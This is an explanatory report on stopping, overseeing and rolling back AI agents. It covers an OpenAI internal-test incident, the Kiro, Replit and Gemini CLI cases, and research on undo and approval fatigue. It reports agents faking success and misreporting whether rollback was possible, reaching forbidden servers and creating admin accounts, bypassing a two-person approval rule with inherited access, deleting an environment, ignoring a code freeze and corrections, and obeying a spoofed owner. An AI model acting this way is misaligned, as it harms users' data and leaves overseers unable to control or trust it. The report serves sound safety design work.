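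Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July attack, which came from tests that OpenAI launched on July 8. To prevent the attack, the company would have needed to keep its tests paused until it understood what the agents were doing. It had a second chance on July 5, when responders cut the agents off, but it restarted two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident had not yet understood the significance of the messages between agents, which one of its teams had seen in May.

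OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June decision looks worse in hindsight, since responders to hacking tests presumably see a lot of strange activity that turns out not to matter. But the threshold for pausing should have been low, because pausing an internal test delays research without interrupting any customer's service.

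Even on July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. Responders investigated while the agents were still running. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted early the next morning.

### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

Perez argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice as well as a technical one, and divides it into four dimensions. The table applies them to the two cases.

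| Dimension | What it asks | Davis escalator | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, from where, how quickly and with what side effects? | Anyone can stop the steps from the top or bottom. | OpenAI could end the tests. Hugging Face could only block access to its own systems. |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and against whose objection? | Anyone present. | OpenAI. It has since promised to clarify which staff decide. |
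| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough to justify a stop? | A person caught in the steps. | OpenAI is now developing triggers based on severity. |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts in the decision? | Any rider's, since the danger takes no expertise to see. | Several teams and an outside company each knew part of what was happening. |

Epistemic standing is the least familiar of the four. In a process plant, a trained operator's reading of the gauges counts for more than a visitor's worry, for good reason. The OpenAI case is harder because the relevant knowledge was spread out. A security responder may know that an agent has reached a forbidden server, while an alignment researcher knows what the agent's messages suggest about its intentions. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the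 incident "primarily as a security issue". It now plans to specify which teams must join the response to such incidents, and who can decide to pause an activity and approve its restart.

The scheme is useful for finding gaps, but good answers to all four questions don't ensure that anyone acts. At Davis, the button worked, everyone had authority to press it, and a trapped man was reason enough to do so. But the riders had no duty to press it, or perhaps didn't know they could.

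### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and voluntary frameworks, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

No American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. South Korea has a provision for an "emergency shutdown", but it applies only when a government agency requests one. Perez also found no provision for halting a running model in the leading AI developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI nevertheless halted one in July, so a developer can sometimes stop a running model without a rule that provides for it.

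The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit clause on stopping an AI system. The supplier of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A separate article requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need, or when they can restart the system.

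The clause does not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, an ordinary coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not count as high-risk.

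Seven out of forty is low, but it may overstate the gap. Courts and regulators can also stop AI systems under general law, and Perez's incident data include cases where they did. New legal powers would not have changed much in either case here, because everyone at Davis had permission to press the button and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to end its own tests. But a legal duty to set triggers and name a decision-maker might have helped OpenAI in June.

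### When everyone in a team could act

Trained teams can have a similar problem. Clinicians in Chicago sometimes left the emergency cards in the drawer because someone else was running the crisis, and nobody at Knight Capital clearly had the job of disconnecting its trading system. First-aid courses address this by teaching people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance.

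A company that runs agents can make one person on each shift responsible for watching and stopping them. Other employees may then feel excused from acting, and the named person may be asleep or in a meeting when the trouble starts, so it makes sense for everyone else to keep permission to stop the agents. If several agents work as a team, the company could also try naming one of them as safety lead. That agent could be wrong about what the team has done, so it should not replace the person.

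### The danger of stopping too much

If everyone has a stop control, some people will use it without good reason. A sudden halt can throw escalator riders off balance, and Perez warns that an unnecessary stop can injure them. This makes it easier to understand why the Washington transit authority used to keep quiet about its stop buttons, although a rider died there too.

Some systems are dangerous to stop abruptly, even for a good reason. In a chemical plant, shutting equipment down in the wrong order can cause the release operators were trying to prevent. Stopping one train affects the others on the line. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data split between two places. Cloudflare's kill switch took down customers' websites when engineers used it on a harmless testing tool. For such systems, the EU clause is right to require a safe state and not just a halt.

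Attackers can also use stop controls against a system. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. This agent obeyed too readily, whereas much of the worry about stop controls is that a capable agent might resist them.

Governments can also order a stop that is wrong, or that outsiders can't evaluate. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including companies using one of them to defend computer systems. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already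 known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access returned on July 1. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the stop was worth almost three weeks without the models.

These cases strongly support limiting what a stop does, but they are a weaker argument for limiting who can use it. Anyone at the company should still be able to pause an agent that sorts email or edits code, as in the sample runbook. If an agent controls physical equipment, or many customers depend on it, the company may need a slower shutdown and a trained person to run it. Either way, the pause should leave files and accounts as they are. Only someone whose identity the system has checked by more than a display name should be able to delete data, hand over access or restart the agent.

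## Operations agents that must choose whether to undo their own changes

In most of the incidents so far, a person had to choose the fallback. An operations agent, which runs and repairs computer systems, may work when nobody is watching, so it has to notice its own mistakes and decide whether to reverse them. To do that, it needs an accurate record of its changes. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, had no such record when it lost a user's files in July 2025.

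### Gemini CLI: files in a folder that never existed

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out the agent when it failed to create a new folder and then tried to move his files there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one file. Gupta was using Windows, where moving a file to a missing folder can rename the file instead. Each file probably took the same new name and replaced the one before it.

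According to Vanlightly, the agent checked its work by listing the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. But the folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded or destroyed the files. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem.

LatestLY reports that when Gupta asked for the files back, the agent kept trying to move them out of the missing folder, then gave up and told him, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically".

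Stopping was the right decision by then, because the agent had no copy to restore. It could have kept the change reversible by copying the files and checking the copies before deleting the originals.

### Whether agents keep going after a mistake

Gupta's agent eventually stopped, but in Railway's experience agents often don't. In the company's post about the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent "tends to keep going" and sometimes makes things worse.

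This is one platform's view, and the post gives no figures to support it. Railway also had a reason to stress the agent's behaviour, since its own API had carried out the deletion without a delay. The comparison also makes people look more careful than they are, since some pilots land from unstable approaches.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible. These agents often faked success instead of reporting failure. But in 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so an agent that stopped at every mistake would abandon a lot of work it could have finished.

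*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often carrying on after an error does harm. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, email, payments and similar tasks. An agent in AppWorld writes a block of code that makes several changes, such as adding an item to a cart, saving an address and placing an order. If the order fails, the first two changes have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again. In 71% of such failures, the new code repeated changes the old code had already made.

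They examined a random sample of 200 failures and could both confirm the partial changes and judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of those, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of about 25%, with a margin of error from 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 recoveries duplicated something, four deleted data, for example by emptying a cart the user had filled earlier, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Across the whole sample, 51 recoveries included a harmful action, and the agents left the damage unrepaired in 49.

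These rates may not hold for current agents. Almost all the confirmed failures were in the shopping app, and most came from older or smaller models, including GPT-4 Turbo (harm in 8 of 24), GPT-4o (6 of 22) and gpt-oss-20b (11 of 77). Some of the new mistakes could have happened even without an earlier failure.

Correcting an agent doesn't always help. *Wink* (2026) studied coding agents that were corrected after going wrong. When they failed to recover, the most common reason was that the agent disregarded the correction (37% of these cases).

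### How STRATUS undoes a bad repair

Alternatively, the agent can try changes while a fixed rule reverses any that make the system worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built this way to repair cloud systems without human help. One agent detects faults, another diagnoses them, a third makes repairs and a fourth undoes repairs. Each repair goes through five steps.

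1. **Require an undo.** The software around the agents blocks commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. A file deletion, for instance, becomes a move to a backup disk.
2. **Record the starting point.** STRATUS saves the state of the system and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. No other STRATUS agent may change the system until the repair is over.
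3. **Act.** The repair agent carries out its plan, using at most 20 commands.
4. **Compare.** If the system has crashed or its score is higher than at the start, the undo agent reverses the commands, beginning with the last.
5. **Check and retry.** STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy. If not, the repair agent can try a different plan, up to nine more times.

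In one of the paper's examples, a service starts with a severity score of 15. The agent switches the service off, which raises the score to 24, then installs a different version and starts three copies of it. The new version is faulty, and the score reaches 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, the undo agent restores the old version and the score returns to 15. The original fault is still there, but the next attempt starts without the added problem of a bad update.

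STRATUS waits until the end of a plan to compare the scores because a good repair can make things worse for a while. In another of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. If an agent reversed every step that raised the score, it would never complete this repair.

Chen and colleagues prove that a repair can't leave the score higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else is changing the system. It also covers only the state after each repair or undo, so customers would still have had worse service while the score was at 30.

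In STRATUS, the model plans the repairs but doesn't consider whether to reverse them. Chen and colleagues describe the undo agent as "arguably not intelligent" because it only works backwards through a list. STRATUS therefore tests whether undo helps, but not whether a model would choose to use it.

### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that run small cloud systems and introduce faults into them. They also tested versions without undo and without retries. The table shows how many problems each version solved using GPT-4o.

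| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 (69%) | 9 (50%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23%) | 9 (50%) |
| One attempt only | 2 (15%) | 2 (11%) |

Retrying helped little on AIOpsLab unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, but removing undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS could clear the alert by restarting the affected parts of the application, because restarting removed the artificial fault. A lasting fault, such as a wrong setting, would usually remain after a restart, so ITBench is a poor test of undo.

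AIOpsLab is a better test but a small one, and the result depended on the model's randomness setting. The full system solved 69% of problems at the lowest setting and between 33% and 56% at four higher ones. It was also slow, averaging about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

A larger test with newer models makes undo look less important. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on STRATUS, ran several agents on 90 problems, three times each. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the best result of any agent, which they credit to undo-and-retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo rule, repaired 75.6% with the same model.

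The order reversed when the researchers added brief, unrelated faults like those in a busy real system. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible problem they saw, so that tendency doesn't explain why STRATUS fell more. STRATUS may have reversed some good repairs because an unrelated fault raised the severity score while they were under way, but the overall rates can't confirm this.

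Retrying seems to help an agent that has misunderstood the problem. Without the added faults, STRATUS with Sonnet repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts on those, compared with 1.9 when its diagnosis was correct. Claude Code repaired 54% of the failures it had misdiagnosed.

### Whether agents choose a fallback unprompted

There is little evidence on how agents choose whether to undo their own changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, calls rollback "the rarest capability". It notes that the popular benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench grade whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories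 and test systems. There seem to be no published figures on how often agents make a backup before a destructive command, choose rollback without being told to, or describe the recovery options correctly.

The evidence on backups is limited to single cases and proposed rules. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash was told first to archive one file and finally to delete everything in the documents folder. The model made the archive inside that folder, then deleted it along with the rest. It was following its instructions, but a person would probably have asked whether the user wanted to delete the new archive.

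*FIRE* (2026) instead uses software to enforce the precaution, with one rule that blocks risky database commands until the agent has made a sufficient backup. The definition of "sufficient" matters, because an archive like Gemini's might satisfy a rule that checked only whether a copy existed.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give the agent a tool to request a rollback, but a separate reviewing model decides whether to carry it out. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, because an agent may overlook its own errors. If it approves a rollback, the system returns to the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem and keeps notes on what went wrong. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives on three benchmarks. That figure reflects the whole method, so it doesn't measure how good the agents were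 at asking for rollbacks.

An agent that remembers finding a key before the rollback may act as if it still has the key afterwards, so Yu and colleagues keep general lessons in the notes but discard claims about the current state. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and its surroundings together, while preserving a memory of failed attempts.

An agent's ability to describe its recovery options is no better measured. The Replit agent said that rollback was impossible, but it worked. The agents in *Failure as a Process* often made failed work look successful. Gemini CLI was apparently right that the files were gone, but it reached that conclusion after searching for them in a directory that never existed.

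An agent that decides to undo a change may still be unable to reconstruct what was there before. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's own instructions. Putting back a saved copy restored the original behaviour as closely as the researchers could measure. An undo that a model wrote from scratch restored it less closely, scoring about 0.16 below the saved copy's 0.95.

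Trofimov and Novikov found a related weakness when they asked a model to label each of its operations so that software could ignore a repeat with the same label. In 17 test cases, the labels didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new ones. Software could compare the content of the operations instead, but that would also block some repeats that the task requires, such as putting a product back in a cart after clearing it.

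### What an agent can't take back

STRATUS made changes only inside a test system that it could restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to put it back, and nobody outside the system can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup can satisfy only the first condition.

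Messages and payments usually don't meet the last condition. An agent can often offset part of their effect, which researchers call compensation, but not all of it.

| What the agent did | What it can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message to the wrong person | Send a correction | The person may have read it |
| Made a payment that has settled | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse or have spent the money |
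| Gave customers wrong answers | Correct later answers | Customers may have acted on the wrong ones |
| Edited a file that a colleague then changed | Merge the two versions | Someone has to settle any overlapping edits |
| Made a change before the required approval | Reverse the change | The agent still acted without approval |

Researchers disagree about which actions an agent can compensate for. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), an agent can compensate for an unwanted notification by sending a cancellation, while *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tags sending notifications as irreversible. Either position can be reasonable, depending on whether the recipient has acted on the message. Payments are a clearer case. *Revisable by Design* (2026) lists a settled transaction as irreversible, along with deleting unique data that has no backup.

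Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them, or 21%, in the least reversible of five classes. The share rises to 57% without the lowest class, which is mainly for reading data and contains most of the tools. The ratings are drafts, and the true number may be higher. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 rated the tool as harder to undo.

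STRATUS's rule of blocking any action that has no undo would stop an agent from sending most messages or paying anyone. A company could instead have the agent ask a person to approve these actions, but the requests would be frequent. Waghmare and Sufi applied such an approval rule to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, and it would have produced 1,904 requests. Requiring approval for every change of any kind would have produced 1,895, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions.

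It is harder to notice when other people have built on a change, because undoing it can appear to work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it had looked before the agent started, but it also destroyed the other person's row. Restoring a whole file from a snapshot also erased a colleague's later edits.

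The software combined the two versions when the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A simpler safeguard is to restore the old copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.

STRATUS avoids this problem by assuming that nobody else is making changes, which is rarely true of a live database. Its severity score wouldn't reveal the loss either, because a missing row may not trigger an alert or make a machine unhealthy.

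## Making fallbacks visible and cheap in agent deployments

Agents don't reliably notice and undo their own mistakes, so the companies that deploy them have to make fallbacks easy for people to use. People use a fallback only if it works and they know about it, recognise that they need it, can reach it, are authorised to use it, and find it easier than carrying on. Each condition calls for different measures. Most of these are inexpensive, but researchers have tested few of them with people who supervise agents.

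### Restore drills and backups the agent can't reach

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a restore drill, which tests that a backup loads and the data is there. An engineer exports the live database to a file, loads the file into a spare, empty database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live version, and looks at a few recent rows in the most important tables. Railway advises writing down how long the restore took, which is roughly how long an outage would last, and how old the export was, which is how much recent work the company would lose.

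Railway's drill ends with the engineer deleting the practice database, which is on the same server as the live one. A wrong name in the command could delete the live database instead. GitLab lost its main database to a similar mix-up. Practising on a separate server avoids this risk.

A backup is safe from an agent if the agent can't delete it with its own account or any password it might find. Railway charges $0.015 a month per gigabyte of storage, so 30 daily exports of 10 gigabytes each would cost $4.50 a month. But Railway's worked example creates the storage inside the same project as the database and gives the backup job the keys to it. An agent with full access to the project might be able to delete both the database and its backups. Storing the backups with another company, which Railway also suggests, is safer.

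A successful restore drill proves that the backup worked that day. Any drill would have revealed that GitLab's exports were empty. Each drill takes some of an engineer's time and creates an extra copy of customers' data to protect.

Companies also need to be able to undo changes to the agent itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing this rollback too. Restoring an agent's old instructions may not be enough if its memory or tools have changed since.

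### Showing the way back where the damage appears

When a table is empty, the screen should show when the last backup was made and how to restore it. Coding tools often hide this information. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, a user of the coding tool Cursor couldn't find its checkpoints. The reply explained that the restore icon appears only when the pointer is over an earlier message. According to another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button by design.

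Claude Code has a subtler version of this problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind menu offers to restore code only if Claude Code has recorded file edits after the chosen point, and it doesn't record changes made by shell commands. If an agent deleted files with a shell command and made no other edits, the user would see no option to restore them. The user might conclude that the files were gone, even if there was a copy in Git, the version-control system most programmers use.

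*Review and revert agent changes*, a Microsoft help page for the code editor VS Code, lists the right recovery method for each kind of change. For databases and deployments, the method is to use the outside service's own controls. The page is useful, but users have to think to look for it.

The evidence for showing people what to do is mixed. Surgical teams missed far fewer steps when they had a checklist, but clinicians in Chicago barely increased their use of emergency cards after their department put the cards in every anaesthesia machine. A timely prompt may work better than a stored card. Pilots who broke off an unstable approach were much more likely to recall someone prompting them than pilots who landed. Prompts to roll back have to be selective, though, because users would soon ignore them if they appeared after every small error.

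Agents can get reminders as well. Yu and colleagues remind the agent after every step that it can ask for a rollback. They compared this agent with versions that had neither the reminder nor the rollback tool, so their results don't show whether the reminder itself helps.

### How closely people watch agents

An always-visible display could show whether the agent is planning, waiting or acting, whether it is connected to a test or live system, and what it did last. This information should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the agent's own account can be wrong.

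How much such a display would help depends on how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.

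Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have supervised it differently from the start. Someone who approves every action can also stop the agent by refusing one, so some of the rise in interruptions may come from users replacing refusals with interruptions.

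Few of these interruptions seem to be emergencies. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The five most common reasons cover about two thirds of the sample, and none is specifically about preventing damage. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and the data end in early 2026, so habits may have changed with newer models.

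Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a single view of the task that people can open at any time to check progress, change the goal or take control, instead of waiting for the agent to ask for attention.

### What users do after an agent goes wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate to them. They then gave 73 experienced users five short scenarios each, with a different type of failure in each scenario. The users rated how serious and how noticeable each failure was, and described how they would respond immediately and in the longer term.

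Participants expected types of failure that seemed more serious to be harder to notice (the correlation was −0.61). Serious but inconspicuous failures included agents getting around security controls, taking important actions without asking and misreporting what they had done. A good fallback is most likely to go unused in these cases. But the ratings measure what people expected to notice, and a test in which agents secretly made mistakes could give a different result.

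One participant said that after an agent went beyond its task, they compared the files from before and after, discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. Another stopped the agent and left its work out of the project. Both were willing to delegate again. The study doesn't count how many participants chose rollback, so it can't show how often people use it.

The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36%). Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and more checking. Changing an instruction is quick, but it works only if the agent follows it, and Lemkin's agent did not follow his instruction to freeze the code.

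In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe supervising an agent less closely but might not notice it while it was happening. Professional pilots also missed changes on a display designed to show them, so a display alone is a weak safeguard.

Mittal and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in order, and giving users screenshots or short replays so they don't have to rely on the agent's report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well people supervise. A company could do this by connecting an agent to the wrong test system during a drill and timing how long the operator takes to notice. Designing a display and repeating these drills take more work than adding an activity log.

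### A stop control on every device

People who can instruct an agent from a phone should also be able to stop it from there. GitHub (2026) lets users monitor and steer its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, from its website or mobile app. But steering only sends the model another message, so the phone also needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the model's response.

The stop control also needs a clear label. OpenClaw's users typed instructions and stop commands into the same box, which is how Summer Yue's messages failed to match the stop list. VS Code separates these choices. According to Microsoft's *AI features cheat sheet*, users can steer the agent, queue a message, stop the agent and send a new message, or just stop it. Microsoft also warns that stopping doesn't undo completed work, so a good stop screen would take users straight to the recovery options.

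The evidence comes from incidents such as Yue's, and nobody seems to have tested whether a stop control on the phone reduces damage. It wouldn't help with deletions that take a few seconds. But the control is cheap, and if it can only pause agents, someone who steals the phone can do little more with it than interrupt the agents' work.

### Controls between full delegation and shutdown

Wang and colleagues conclude from 695 incidents that users have ways to hand over authority but almost none to limit it. When Figma's design tool kept copying Apple's weather app, Figma turned off the whole feature. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, Microsoft limited conversation length for everyone. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the product, for instance by going to the computer and ending the process.

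Intermediate controls let an agent do part of a job, such as reading a mailbox but not deleting from it, or preparing an order but not paying. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list instead.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends letting users see the plan before work starts, confirm unusual or irreversible steps, and pause the agent or take over. It also recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and the recycle bin where possible.

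The incidents show that these controls are often missing, but not that adding them prevents harm. Each setting also adds a mode that people can misunderstand. A few settings enforced by software outside the model are safer than a long list that users will set once and forget.

Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on approval steps. The agent can skip the step, the developer may not have included one for the action that matters, or the person may approve everything out of habit.

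### Authority to stop and authority to act

A company can decide in advance who may pause an agent, who may restore data and who may restart work. Those people also need permission in the software. Replit, for example, doesn't let read-only members of a shared workspace restore a database.

Knight Capital is the clearest case for deciding early who can shut a system down, since nobody there had clear authority to disconnect the trading system. But permission alone may do little, judging by the Davis escalator and the emergency cards in Chicago. Training people to act and promising not to punish false alarms take more effort than writing the rule.

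Authority can also pass to an agent by accident. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited the access of an engineer who had asked it to fix a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, taking an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Giving an agent its own account, with fewer rights than the person directing it, would prevent it from inheriting that person's access, though someone would have to maintain those rights.

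### Making it cheap to go back

Soft delete makes recovery easy because the data is still there. It has to cover every route to deletion, which it didn't at PocketOS. The agent also shouldn't be able to permanently remove the deleted data, and the waiting period before permanent removal should be longer than a holiday weekend. Soft delete requires extra storage and delays the destruction of data that a customer has asked the company to erase. It doesn't usually protect data that an agent overwrites instead of deleting.

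Frequent checkpoints make it easier to decide to roll back, because less work is lost. The evidence from agents is mixed, since undo helped STRATUS in one small benchmark but not in the other.

A partial rollback restores lost data without discarding later work. Railway's point-in-time recovery creates a second database from the earlier data and leaves the damaged one running. An engineer can then copy the missing rows into the damaged database without losing newer orders. This takes longer than replacing the whole database, and the engineer has to know which rows belong together.

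*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a system that automates a similar choice for an agent that has acted on a false memory. The system traces which later steps depended on that memory, keeps those that have other trustworthy support, and redoes the rest. It can't undo effects outside the agent's own records.

Research on rollback is sparse. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, and even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

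### What coding agents' checkpoints restore

Most coding agents now save checkpoints automatically, but the checkpoints vary in what they cover. The table draws on the Cursor threads and documentation from Anthropic, Microsoft, GitHub, Tabnine and the coding agent Cline (Cline's *Checkpoints*).

| Tool | What a rollback restores | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools | Misses shell commands, most edits by subagents, and linked files |
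| VS Code | Affected project files and the chat history | Doesn't reverse terminal commands, deployments or changes in outside services |
| Copilot CLI | The whole project folder, including changes by shell commands | Also removes the user's own later edits and new files, and can't be undone |
| Cursor | File changes since an earlier message | No restore button for cloud or background agents |
| Cline | All project files, saved after every action | Can use a lot of storage and slow down large projects |
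| Tabnine CLI | All files changed since the checkpoint | Saves no checkpoint for shell commands, or when the agent runs without approvals |

These checkpoints would not have saved the databases at PocketOS or Supabase, because the databases were outside the project's files. The checkpoints differ more in how well they protect local files. When Gemini CLI destroyed files by moving them, a checkpoint that covered only changes made with the agent's editing tools would not have preserved them, but Cline's copy of the whole project could have.

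Tabnine's limitation is the most awkward, because an agent that runs without approvals needs rollback more than one whose user checks every step. Copilot CLI's rollback covers more, but it also removes the user's own edits, so someone who has spent an hour correcting the agent's work by hand has a reason to put it off. Replit lets users roll forward again if they have gone back too far, which makes trying a rollback less risky.

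Some tools can keep the good changes when undoing the bad ones. OpenAI says its Codex app can reverse a single passage or file, and can have the agent work in a separate copy of the project. The Hermes agent from Nous Research shows what a rollback would change and keeps the user's own edits unless told otherwise.

Claude Code keeps only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last save. Anthropic advises using Git for permanent history.

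### Automatic fallback

When someone changes a computer's screen resolution, the old setting usually returns after a few seconds unless they confirm the new one. If the screen has become unreadable, they only have to wait. Similarly, an agent's access to a live system could expire after an hour unless a person renews it, or a setting it changes could revert after ten minutes unless a person confirms that everything still works.

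This is attractive because nobody has to know about the fallback, recognise the need for it, reach it or have permission to use it. Expiry also deals with access that outlasts its purpose, a problem in 44 of Wang and colleagues' incidents. Expiry probably wouldn't have stopped Kiro, because the engineer's access was still in use.

VS Code has a setting with the opposite default, for an older type of session that Microsoft is retiring. It keeps the agent's edits after a delay unless the user stops the countdown. This is convenient for a user who is watching, but if the user is away, VS Code keeps the edits without review.

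Automatic reversal can do damage of its own. The safer default depends on what happens if nobody answers.

| Situation | Safer default | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has access to a live system | Access expires between steps | The work stops, but nothing is lost |
| A new network setting could lock engineers out | The setting reverts | The old setting is known to work |
| An agent has installed a security fix | The fix stays | Reverting would reopen the hole |
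| Other people have added data since the change | The change stays and the agent pauses | Reverting could destroy their work |
| An agent is halfway through moving a database | The agent finishes the current step and pauses | Stopping or reversing mid-step could split or lose data |
| An agent controls physical equipment | The equipment moves to a tested safe state | Cutting the power could be dangerous |

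The agent must not be able to confirm its own changes. The person who confirms a change must also check it first, but someone who gets twenty requests a day will probably start clicking "keep" without looking. There seem to be no published tests of automatic fallback with agents, so a company should try it first on changes that would do little harm whether kept or reversed.

### False stops and alarm fatigue

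People stop reading alarms and approval requests, which is a serious objection to adding more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites this "approval fatigue" as a reason to replace most requests with automatic checks. Willison agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have allowed the action in 11% of cases.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and 100 go badly wrong. An alarm detects 90 of those but also goes off in 1% of the other tasks. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of them real.

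Asking for approval only before irreversible actions may reduce the number of requests, depending on the work. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But the approval rule that Waghmare and Sufi tried didn't reduce the number of requests. Almost half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, and the two studies defined irreversibility differently, so a company should count the requests its own agents would produce.

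False stops are easier to tolerate than false alarms, because software can pause an agent for a minute and run a second check without alerting anyone. Only requests for a person's attention have to stay rare.

### Whether undo makes people careless

People may take more risks if they think they can undo the consequences. Cline encourages this by telling users that they can let the agent "move fast and roll back if something goes wrong" instead of carefully reviewing every change, and that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero".

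For files inside the project, that is reasonable advice. But people may carry the habit over to things the checkpoint doesn't cover. In a hypothetical year, a team's agents make 100 mistakes that cost $100 each to repair and one irreversible mistake that costs $10,000, for a total of $20,000. Checkpoints reduce the cost of an ordinary mistake to $10, but the team now checks half as carefully, and both kinds of mistake double. The ordinary ones now cost $2,000 and the irreversible ones $20,000, so the team is $2,000 worse off than before it had checkpoints.

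If carelessness had doubled only the ordinary mistakes, the total would have fallen to $12,000. Companies should therefore keep strict limits on whatever the checkpoint doesn't cover, and list it on the restore screen. Waghmare and Sufi similarly argue that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

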